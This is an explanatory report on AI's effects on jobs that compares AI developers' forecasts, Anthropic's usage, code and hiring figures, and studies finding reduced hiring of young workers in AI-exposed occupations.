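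Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has described AI differently to different audiences. In a public letter in July 2025, he criticized others in the industry who wanted to automate all valuable work, and said Meta would give people AI to pursue their own goals. Six months later, he told investors that a single talented person was now completing projects that used to need big teams.

The table sorts the main statements by what they claim.

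| Speaker and date | Claim | Workers meant | Measure | Can be checked by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg, July 2025 | AI assists people | Everyone | None | No date |
| Pichai, June 2025 | Tasks change, jobs remain | Google's engineers | Headcount | End of 2026 |
| Cherny, February 2026 | Tasks change, jobs remain | "Great engineers" | None | No date |
| Huang, May and June 2025 | Old jobs go, new ones appear | Everyone | None | No date |
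| Altman, June 2025 | Old jobs go, new ones appear | Unnamed classes of job | None | No date |
| Amodei, May 2025 | Large losses | Entry-level office workers | Half of jobs, unemployment of 10 to 20% | May 2030 |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Large losses implied | Software engineers | Share of the work AI can do | January 2027 |
| Suleyman, February 2026 | Large losses implied | Lawyers, accountants and other office staff | Share of tasks AI can do | August 2027 |

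Apart from Pichai's, the reassuring statements include no date or measure, so no future data could prove them wrong. The warnings have dates, so the developers who made them run more risk of being proved wrong. But two of the three warnings with dates are about what AI can do, and a developer can be right about that and wrong about employment.

### Automation and augmentation in the Economic Index

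Anthropic also publishes data on how people use Claude in its Economic Index, which began in February 2025. The company samples conversations, matches each one to a task in the US government's database of occupations, and has Claude sort them by how the person worked with it.

Anthropic counts a conversation as automation if the person hands over a whole task with little further discussion, or only reports results back, for instance by pasting in error messages until the program runs. It counts a conversation as augmentation if the person improves a piece of work with Claude over several exchanges, or asks it to explain something or check work already done.

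These are the shares Anthropic has reported for its website and apps. The rest of the conversations fitted neither class.

| Period | Automation | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | 43% | 57% |
| August 2025 | 49% | 47% |
| November 2025 | 45% | 52% |

Companies that connect their own software to Claude use it differently from people on its website. In August 2025 Anthropic classed 77 percent of the companies' traffic as automation. Coding has been moving from the website to these direct connections, according to a summary on AIDIRECTORY, a directory of AI tools. This shift can lower the website's automation share even while people automate more work in total.

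Augmentation can reduce the number of jobs, so the 52 percent augmentation figure does not show that AI mostly helps workers keep theirs. In a hypothetical office, ten analysts spend 400 hours a week writing reports. They start drafting with Claude and revising each report together with it, which halves the time a report takes. Customers order 20 percent more reports. The work now takes 240 hours a week (400 × 1.2 × 0.5), enough for six people, so four of the ten jobs are no longer needed even though every conversation with Claude counts as augmentation.

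A second office gives Claude a backlog of old records that nobody had time to tidy. Every conversation there counts as automation, but the staff have as much work as before.

The effect on jobs depends on how much time each task takes and how much more of it people want, just as dock jobs depended on hours per ton and the amount of cargo. A share of conversations measures neither of these, and it leaves out people who never use Claude, including those an employer never hired.

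The classes give some information about jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment fell mainly in occupations where AI automates work. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, written for the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) used the Index to identify the occupations that use Claude most. They found slower wage growth in those occupations but no detectable effect on employment.

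Anthropic's researchers have also used the Index to measure how far actual use lags behind what AI could do. Anthropic reports that AI could in theory do 94 percent of the tasks in computer and mathematical jobs and 90 percent in office and administrative ones. Claude actually covered about 33 percent of the computer and mathematical tasks, according to the newsletter *The Entry Point Is Closing*, which predicts that the gap will close and calls it a timeline. According to City AM's *Anthropic*, the company's own researchers thought the gap might last for years, because companies face legal limits, have trouble connecting AI to their systems and need people to oversee it. Neither the 94 percent nor the 33 percent figure indicates how many people employers will keep.

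### How much of Anthropic's code Claude writes

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude, the company's AI model, wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to its main codebase in May. Before Claude Code appeared in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits, according to The State of AI, an industry website. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, Anthropic stated that Claude wrote over 90 percent of code contributions in September, and that engineers increasingly "direct and review" its work instead of writing code line by line.

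According to the filing, the average engineer also contributed more than 45 times as much code per day between July and September as in 2024. Montoro (2026) points out in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* that Anthropic did not define a contribution, which could be a line of code or a whole set of changes. Anthropic also did not give the share of Claude's code that went into use without human changes.

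In March 2025 Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90 percent of code in three to six months and essentially all of it in a year. At Anthropic as a whole, AI's share of code passed 90 percent some time between May and September 2026. Amodei was right about the direction but roughly a year too early, even for his own company.

Lines of code are a poor measure of how much work gets done. In a poll of 130 Anthropic employees, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview, a Claude model from the spring of 2026, as without AI. Anthropic thought that estimate was probably too high, according to Live in the Future, a website that follows AI's effects on work. At the time, engineers were adding eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–24. These figures are only loosely comparable with the 45-fold figure because the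 dates and baselines differ, but code has clearly grown much faster than the staff's estimates of their output.

Anthropic's employees now have trouble keeping up with their AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August of that year, the agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. When Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, they were getting much more done and taking on unfamiliar tasks, but some already feared losing the deep technical skill they needed to supervise the AI.

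### Whom Anthropic hired

Anthropic's workforce has grown very fast despite a 45-fold rise in code per engineer. The junior shares in the table below come from the study by Wilmers and colleagues, who all work at the company, as quoted in Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026). The other figures come from the share filing, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026).

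| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| All employees | About 940 (end of 2024) | About 5,300 (September 2026) |
| Junior share of technical hires | 27% (early 2025) | 9% (2026) |
| Junior share of technical staff | 21% (early 2025) | 14% (2026) |
| Revenue per employee over 12 months | $1.4 million (to September 2025) | $6.6 million (to September 2026) |

The 5,300 includes sales, legal and office staff. The number of technical jobs also grew, according to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), a detailed account of the study by the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻. So the number of junior technical staff has almost certainly risen too. Even if the technical departments grew only half as fast as the company, to about 2.8 times their earlier size, they would employ nearly twice as many juniors as before.

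New applicants have had a harder time. The junior share of Anthropic's technical hires fell to a third of its former level, so the company would have had to triple its technical hiring to take on as many beginners as before. Job ads for junior roles fell especially sharply after December 2025. In an internal survey in April 2026, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software-engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI.

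New York's docks also shut out newcomers after 1966, but they were shrinking, whereas Anthropic was growing rapidly while it turned beginners away.

Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told Reason magazine that the company now hires more people with long experience because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before". Experienced researchers used to need large teams to run their experiments, and Claude now does that work. The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI* reports that Clark expects an economic shock when other industries follow. A company that hires only experienced people depends on other employers to train them, so not every employer can do this for long.

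Anthropic's hiring managers now look for autonomy and judgment more than for technical knowledge. One of them has stopped giving coding interviews because Claude does better than the candidates, according to *Anthropic hiring manager says he stopped giving coding interviews* (Cawley, 2026).

New kinds of jobs have also appeared, though not for the same people. The research group Epoch AI studied the developers' public job pages and found that, in a year, sales and related roles grew from 17 to 31 percent of Anthropic's openings and from 18 to 28 percent of OpenAI's. Much of the growth was in technical staff who help customers use AI.

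Anthropic's employees are very well paid. In the third quarter of 2026 the company spent $1.7 billion on pay, stock and benefits, or about $107,000 per employee per month, according to *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026). The registered longshoremen of the 1970s also became a well-paid group that was hard to join.

The argument over automated terminals in Los Angeles applies here too. If Anthropic's revenue per employee had stayed at its level in the year to September 2025, the company would have needed about 25,000 people to earn what it earned in the following year. Under the method used in the union-funded Los Angeles study, the 20,000 or so people it did not employ would count as jobs that AI eliminated. Under the employers' method, the finding would be that staff had multiplied. Neither figure is a good guide to AI's effect on jobs, because Anthropic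 sells the use of its models, and doubling those sales does not require doubling the staff, whether people or AI write the code. In the first nine months of 2026, its revenue was thirteen times what it had been a year earlier. By contrast, an ordinary company whose sales grow by 3 percent a year would have far less new work for its staff if AI raised their output by even a fifth.

Anthropic has begun setting up a system to warn of shrinking roles and a way to move staff into other work. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that steps inside one company are not enough to deal with the loss of entry-level jobs. They also suggest that technology companies give workers shares. Shares would compensate people already on the payroll, as the West Coast fund did in 1960, but not people who never get hired.

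### What the speakers stand to gain

Warnings about job losses can promote a product, just as reassurances can. When Amodei says AI could do the work of half of all entry-level office staff, he is also telling their employers how much they might save on wages. Anthropic needs those customers. It has committed to spend $637 billion on computing, much of which it must pay whether or not it uses the capacity, while many of its customers have made no long-term commitment to buy. Half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, pay it $100,000 a year, and in the third quarter of 2026 those customers spent less than 0.1 percent of their total expenses on its products (Fried 2026, *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*). An investor who believes AI will replace office workers can expect that share to grow many times over.

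The coding figures serve a similar purpose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as a plan to use AI to help develop better AI, and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. In a document meant to sell shares, the claim that Claude writes over 90 percent of the code gives investors evidence that the plan is working.

Nvidia also benefits from reassuring people about jobs, because it sells more chips if companies and governments welcome AI, and voters who fear for their jobs may support taxes or limits on it. Huang's optimism therefore deserves as much caution as Amodei's pessimism. The Port of New York Authority was in a similar position in 1967, when it wanted the dockworkers' cooperation.

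Anthropic published its employment study ten days before it filed to sell shares. Outside researchers interviewed by the Guardian questioned the motives behind the study, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026). The study advertises what Claude can do, but it also includes facts that a company seeking only goodwill would leave out, especially the fall in junior hiring and managers' statements that they had hired fewer people because of AI. The filing has a further safeguard because American law lets investors sue a company for false statements in the document it uses to sell them shares, a penalty that doesn't apply to forecasts in interviews.

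Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh the interests of people its conduct affects as well as those of shareholders. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes this duty without mentioning employment. Under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, so a customer service worker whose employer switched to Claude could not.

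Developers answer that they see the technology before anyone else does. Evidence from programming partly supports them on capability. By September 2026 Claude was writing over 90 percent of Anthropic's own code, about a year later than Amodei had forecast for code in general. Early access helps much less in predicting employment, which depends on what thousands of other companies buy, how they reorganize and whether their customers want more of what they sell. Amodei, Huang and Altman all know the newest models well but disagree about jobs. McCrory, who works for Amodei and has the company's usage records, saw no significant effect on American employment by the summer of 2026.

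## What employment data show about AI so far

By mid-2026, researchers had found no large loss of American jobs that they could trace to AI, but they had found that employers were hiring fewer people in their early twenties for the kinds of office work AI does well. Economists disagree about how much of that decline AI caused, because interest rates rose and the pandemic hiring boom ended around the time chatbots arrived.

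Most of the studies rank occupations by "AI exposure", an estimate of how much of an occupation's work a language model could do, whether or not employers use one. Software developers and customer service staff rank high, and construction workers rank low. Researchers then compare how employment changed in high-ranked and low-ranked occupations after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

### Young workers on American payrolls

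The study that started much of the argument about AI and jobs, by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, uses records from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with more than 26 million American employees. The Stanford economists followed a fixed set of firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers, every month from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI.

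| Workers | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Everyone in the sample | +6% |
| Everyone in the most exposed group | +4% |
| Aged 22–25, three least exposed groups | +10% |
| Aged 22–25, two most exposed groups | −11% |
| Aged 35–49, two most exposed groups | about +10% |

For every 100 jobs that young people held in AI-exposed occupations in 2022, they now hold 89. If those jobs had grown as fast as other young people's jobs, there would be 110, so the actual number is 19 percent lower. Older workers show no comparable gap.

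The economists reported smaller gaps in earlier versions of the paper, 13 percent with data to July 2025 and 16 percent with data to September 2025. They used a different method then, which adjusted for what was happening at each firm. By the current method, the gap was already 15 percent in July 2025 and widened by four points over the next eleven months.

This gap barely affects total employment. People aged 22 to 25 made up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57 percent of them worked in the two groups most exposed to AI. The whole shortfall is therefore little more than 1 percent of the jobs in the sample, and total employment grew by 6 percent over the same period.

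The economists also used the automation and augmentation shares from Anthropic's Economic Index. In occupations with an automation share one standard deviation above average, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew by about 10 percentage points less. Occupations with a higher augmentation share showed no such shortfall, and employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster in them. This is the study's best evidence that AI is involved, because higher interest rates would not obviously hurt young workers specifically in occupations where people hand whole tasks to Claude.

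Still, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen call their results descriptive. In the summary published with the update, they write that the timing is suggestive, but that payroll records can't show how much of the gap is due to AI.

### How a workforce shrinks when nobody loses a job

The gap opened because employers hired fewer people, not because young workers in exposed occupations left or lost their jobs more often. Departures became less frequent after 2022, and the drop was at least as large in the most exposed occupations as elsewhere.

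Suppose an employer has 100 young workers in a job exposed to AI. Each year 20 of them leave for better work or further study, and the employer hires 20 people to replace them. Then it starts using AI and hires only 10 a year.

| | Staff at start | Leave by choice | Dismissed | Hired | Staff at end | Hires as share of starting staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal year | 100 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 100 | 20% |
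| Year 1 | 100 | 20 | 0 | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Year 2 | 90 | 18 | 0 | 10 | 82 | 11% |
| Year 3 | 82 | 16 | 0 | 10 | 76 | 12% |
| Eventually | 50 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 50 | 20% |

An employer with 100 staff, a fifth of whom leave each year, can shrink without layoffs by cutting hiring from 20 people a year to 10. After three years the staff is 24 percent smaller. New York's docks shrank in the same way after 1966. If the employer keeps hiring 10 people a year, the staff settles at 50, because only 10 people then leave each year. The hiring rate is then back to 20 percent of staff and looks healthy, but newcomers have half as many openings as before.

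Different kinds of data would show different parts of this:

- Counts of layoffs and claims for unemployment benefit would show nothing. Graduates who have never had a job usually cannot claim.
- A survey asking workers whether they had lost a job to AI would show nothing either.
- The unemployment rate would rise only while the people who were not hired kept looking for work. A graduate who takes a job in a restaurant counts as employed.
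- Total staff numbers would show the fall but not its cause.
- Counts of hires and departures by age and occupation would show it directly.
- Records that follow individual graduates would show where the people who were not hired ended up.

In August 2026 the polling firm YouGov asked 1,250 American workers whether they had lost a job to AI since 2023, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). About 3 percent said yes, while about 9 percent said AI had helped them get a promotion or other advancement. Both figures could be accurate even if AI had kept thousands of beginners from getting a first job, because people who were never hired had no job to lose.

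### Evidence on hiring

Government records that match workers to employers support the finding on hiring. The records don't list occupations, so Tucker (2026), in the US Census Bureau working paper *You're (not) Hired*, ranked industries within each state by exposure to AI. In the most exposed fifth, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12 percent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT appeared, mainly because employers hired fewer of them and replaced fewer who left. Employment in the less exposed industries stayed stable. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because the workforce had become smaller, as in the example above.

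A second Census Bureau paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), followed university graduates wherever they found work. It sorted degree subjects into ten groups by how many of the tasks in graduates' usual jobs AI could do. Computer science, accounting and journalism ranked high, and nursing and education ranked low. After ChatGPT's release, graduates of the most exposed subjects were 5 percentage points less likely to have a job just after graduating, and their initial earnings fell by 13 percent. The economists compared this with graduating into a large recession (Palmer, *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads*, 2026). The losses shrank with time since graduation but had not disappeared by the end of the data.

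In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger studied firms instead of occupations. They used the online résumés of about 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms, and counted a firm as an AI adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its operations. From early 2023, junior employment at adopters fell relative to other firms, while senior employment kept rising. The junior decline again came from slower hiring, not more departures.

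France shows a similar pattern. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 article for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reports that permanent hires of young people have fallen more in exposed occupations since the end of 2022. Terminations have fallen too. Firms that report using AI intensively employ about as many people in total as would be expected from other firms' records.

### Evidence of little or no effect

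The most precise finding of no effect comes from Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations in late 2023 and 2024 and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared workers whose employers encouraged the use of chatbots with workers whose employers did not. Users saved about 3 percent of their time on average, and the economists could rule out effects on earnings or hours larger than about 1 percent. The data are early, from a time when people mostly used AI to answer questions rather than to carry out long tasks. They also cover only people who had jobs, so they would miss most of a decline in hiring.

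The Budget Lab at Yale University tracks how fast the mix of occupations in the American workforce is changing. Its researchers reported broad stability in the 33 months since ChatGPT's release in a summary for Brookings in October 2025. By June 2026 they still saw no connection between AI use and changes in employment or unemployment, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*. This is consistent with the payroll study, because a change confined to the youngest workers barely alters the mix across the whole workforce.

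Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for a jump in recent graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026, when new graduates enter the job market. They used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. Recent graduates' unemployment did not rise significantly compared with earlier summers, with older graduates or with young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but had stopped looking made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate did not rise significantly either.

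Economists at AI developers have also published research. In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) of Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers, but did find suggestive signs that hiring of young people had slowed. The Economist reports that two Google economists, Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, found that job advertisements in exposed occupations had fallen as sharply for senior workers as for junior ones, and that the fall began before ChatGPT. This seriously challenges the idea that AI is displacing the young in particular. But advertisements can fall without employment falling. If few senior people leave, employers have little reason to advertise senior posts, and senior employment can hold steady while junior employment falls.

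### Why the studies disagree

The main studies compare different people, over different periods, with different things.

| Study | Comparison | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Ages 22–25, more and less exposed occupations | November 2022 to June 2026 | Employment 19% lower |
| Tucker | Ages 22–24, more and less exposed industries | Ten quarters after ChatGPT | Employment down 12% in the most exposed |
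| *Graduating into Disruption* | New graduates, more and less exposed subjects | Before and after ChatGPT | Employment down 5 points, earnings down 13% |
| Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger | Junior staff, AI-adopting and other firms | 2015 to 2025 | Lower at adopters |
| Fairlie and Wu | All recent graduates, against older graduates and young non-graduates | Summer 2026 and earlier summers | No significant rise in unemployment |
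| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish workers whose employers did or did not encourage chatbots | To 2024 | No effect above about 1% |

**Comparison groups.** Fairlie and Wu put nurses and teachers in the same group as programmers, so a loss among programmers would be diluted. They also compared 2026 with earlier years, and those earlier summers would include some of the damage if employers had already cut hiring in 2023. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows how much the choice of comparison group matters. It used the same household survey, but measured how young workers in exposed jobs had fared relative to other young workers, then subtracted the same difference for older workers. It found a relative decline of about 12 or 13 percent, although the number of young people in exposed jobs had hardly changed.

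**Firms and occupations.** An occupation's exposure to AI doesn't show whether a particular employer uses it. Studies of firms that adopt AI avoid that problem, but early adopters may differ from other firms in ways that affect hiring. They may also take customers from firms that don't adopt it, as the automated terminals in Los Angeles took containers from their neighbours, so AI could reduce jobs at those firms too. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations within the same firm to control for anything that affected the whole firm. The results still pointed to a decline for young workers, but were less precise and more sensitive to changes in method.

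The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Higher rates discourage hiring, so they could explain a decline that started in late 2022. But occupations more exposed to AI are, on average, less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive and barely exposed. After adjusting for this sensitivity, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was about 18 percentage points. The sensitivity measure predates 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss some of the effect on office work. Tucker estimates that interest rates could account for up to a quarter of the relative decline.

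Young people's employment in exposed occupations rose by 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the pandemic hiring boom, and that reversal was complete by late 2022. A return to normal cannot explain the other 17 points, which came later. Hill (2026) points out in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market* that earnings of graduates in the most exposed subjects had also begun to weaken before ChatGPT.

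Allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap, from 18 points to 9, and makes it only marginally significant. In another version of the sample, the gap shrinks from 19 points to 6, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. This might mean that something else is harming young graduates, such as schooling they missed in the pandemic. Or AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, in which case allowing for education removes part of AI's own effect. The data cannot show which explanation is right.

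**Remote work.** Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and job advertisements and found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent effect of AI on junior hiring, perhaps because beginners are harder to train remotely. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied a similar method to the payroll data, and AI exposure still predicted a decline. But Fairlie and Wu found some sign that unemployment in 2026 was related to remote work.

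ADP's clients are larger than the average American firm, and its sample has more exposed occupations than the country does. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers grew to 13 points in the ADP data but to only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large official survey, and the smaller figure could be due to chance. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. They disagree about education, health and public administration, where the official survey shows young people in exposed jobs gaining ground. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey explain some of the difference. The rest of the difference suggests that the national decline is smaller than 19 percent, and that some young people who would have joined a bank or a software firm now do office work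 in a hospital or a school.

Other researchers blame the wider job market for young graduates' difficulties. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) names a low hiring rate as a major cause. William Rodgers and Alice Kassens, writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, describe a "low-hire, low-fire" economy, in which firms keep their staff but rarely add to it. This most harms people looking for a first job. Rodgers and Kassens still attribute about a third of the rise in unemployment among 18- to 24-year-olds to growing demand for AI skills, according to Higher Ed Dive. Smith (2026) of the Dallas Fed concludes in *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates* that AI has reduced demand for jobs whose tasks it does more efficiently than people.

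Job market data may soon help separate these explanations. Berger (2026), in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)*, saw growing evidence in September that the American recovery had regained momentum. If firms hire more people overall but still take on fewer beginners in exposed occupations, a weak economy will no longer be a good explanation.

On present evidence, AI has probably reduced the hiring of young people for office jobs exposed to AI. The decline has lasted more than three years after the pandemic boom unwound, and it is largest where people use AI to automate tasks. The size of the effect is uncertain, and the 19 percent estimate is more likely to be too high than too low.

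There are fewer signs of layoffs. The *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) uses the state's unemployment claims, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that it shows suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed workers with degrees. That would differ from the payroll data, and California, with its many technology companies, may be unusual or may be seeing the effect early.

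### Pay

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between occupations more and less exposed to AI. Starting pay for young people showed no clear relationship with exposure. This is some evidence that the cause is not students avoiding the more exposed occupations. If it were, employers would have to raise starting pay to attract the few who applied.

Payroll records cannot include the pay of people who were never hired. *Graduating into Disruption* attributes about half of the 13 percent fall in graduates' earnings to lower pay within the industries that usually employ them, and the rest to graduates ending up in lower-paid industries, such as restaurants and shops. A firm that hires half as many junior analysts at the same salary has not cut anyone's pay, but the graduates it turned away may earn far less.

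Edlich and Slok, however, found slower wage growth in the occupations that use Claude most. Across 321 occupations, they put the loss of real wage growth after 2023 at 6.7 percent. The effect was largest for service workers and the lowest paid, and there was none for top earners. Low-paid workers had received unusually large raises when employers were short of staff after the pandemic, so part of this slowdown may be a return to normal.

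### What people expect

Expectations about jobs can change before employment does. In 2026 Larry Fink, chief executive of the investment firm BlackRock, said he feared that unemployment among that year's graduates could be the highest in years, even without a recession. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, expected fewer entry-level openings for young people. Fairlie and Wu quote both men, but their figures for the summer did not support Fink's fear.

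Such warnings could still affect employment figures later. If they steer students away from exposed occupations, fewer young people will work in them even if employers offer as many jobs as before, and researchers could mistake the students' choice for displacement.

Evidence is mixed on whether students are already changing what they study in response to AI. A Goldman Sachs researcher quoted by Fortune (2026) thinks students may be changing subjects faster than in past shifts because AI gets so much attention. The Economic Innovation Group's *How Students and Recent Grads are Responding to the Rise of AI* did not find students avoiding degrees exposed to AI.

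### Developers' statements compared with the data

In July 2026, McCrory said that AI had had no significant impact on the American labour market. This is right about total employment but misleading about people in their early twenties. Research he published with Massenkoff earlier that year had noted signs of slower hiring among them.

The same problem affects a remark by OpenAI's Brad Lightcap, who said in June 2025 that the company had seen no evidence of employers replacing entry-level workers wholesale. Employers were not dismissing beginners in large numbers, and still aren't. But by July, young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI was already 15 percent below where it would otherwise have been.

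Young people in occupations exposed to AI held 11 percent fewer jobs in June 2026 than in November 2022. This contradicts, at least for them, the general assurance that AI changes tasks while jobs remain. The assurance has held so far for workers over 35. Boris Cherny's claim that "great engineers" matter more than ever may be true of experienced programmers, but employment has fallen among young software developers.

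Entry-level employment has moved in the direction Amodei forecast, but the change is far smaller than the one he described. If the gap in the payroll data kept widening by four points every eleven months, it would reach about 36 percent by May 2030, whereas he said AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs. The two measures differ, and the pace may change because AI is improving quickly. The unemployment rate in June 2026, soon after the start of the period his unemployment forecast covered, was still far below the range he gave.

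Several statements cannot be tested yet. Suleyman's forecast about office tasks and Amodei's about software engineering extend into 2027, and neither is about employment. The payroll data do not identify firms, so they cannot be used to check Pichai's expectation about Google's engineers.

The data are weakest on whether new jobs will replace the old ones, as Huang and Altman expect. About 6 percent of the workers in the YouGov survey said they had found a job that did not exist before AI, but nobody has checked those answers against official records. Exposure rankings are based on the tasks in existing occupations, so they can't include work that has no occupation code yet. In August 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics published its own *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026), which may at least let researchers use the same ranking.
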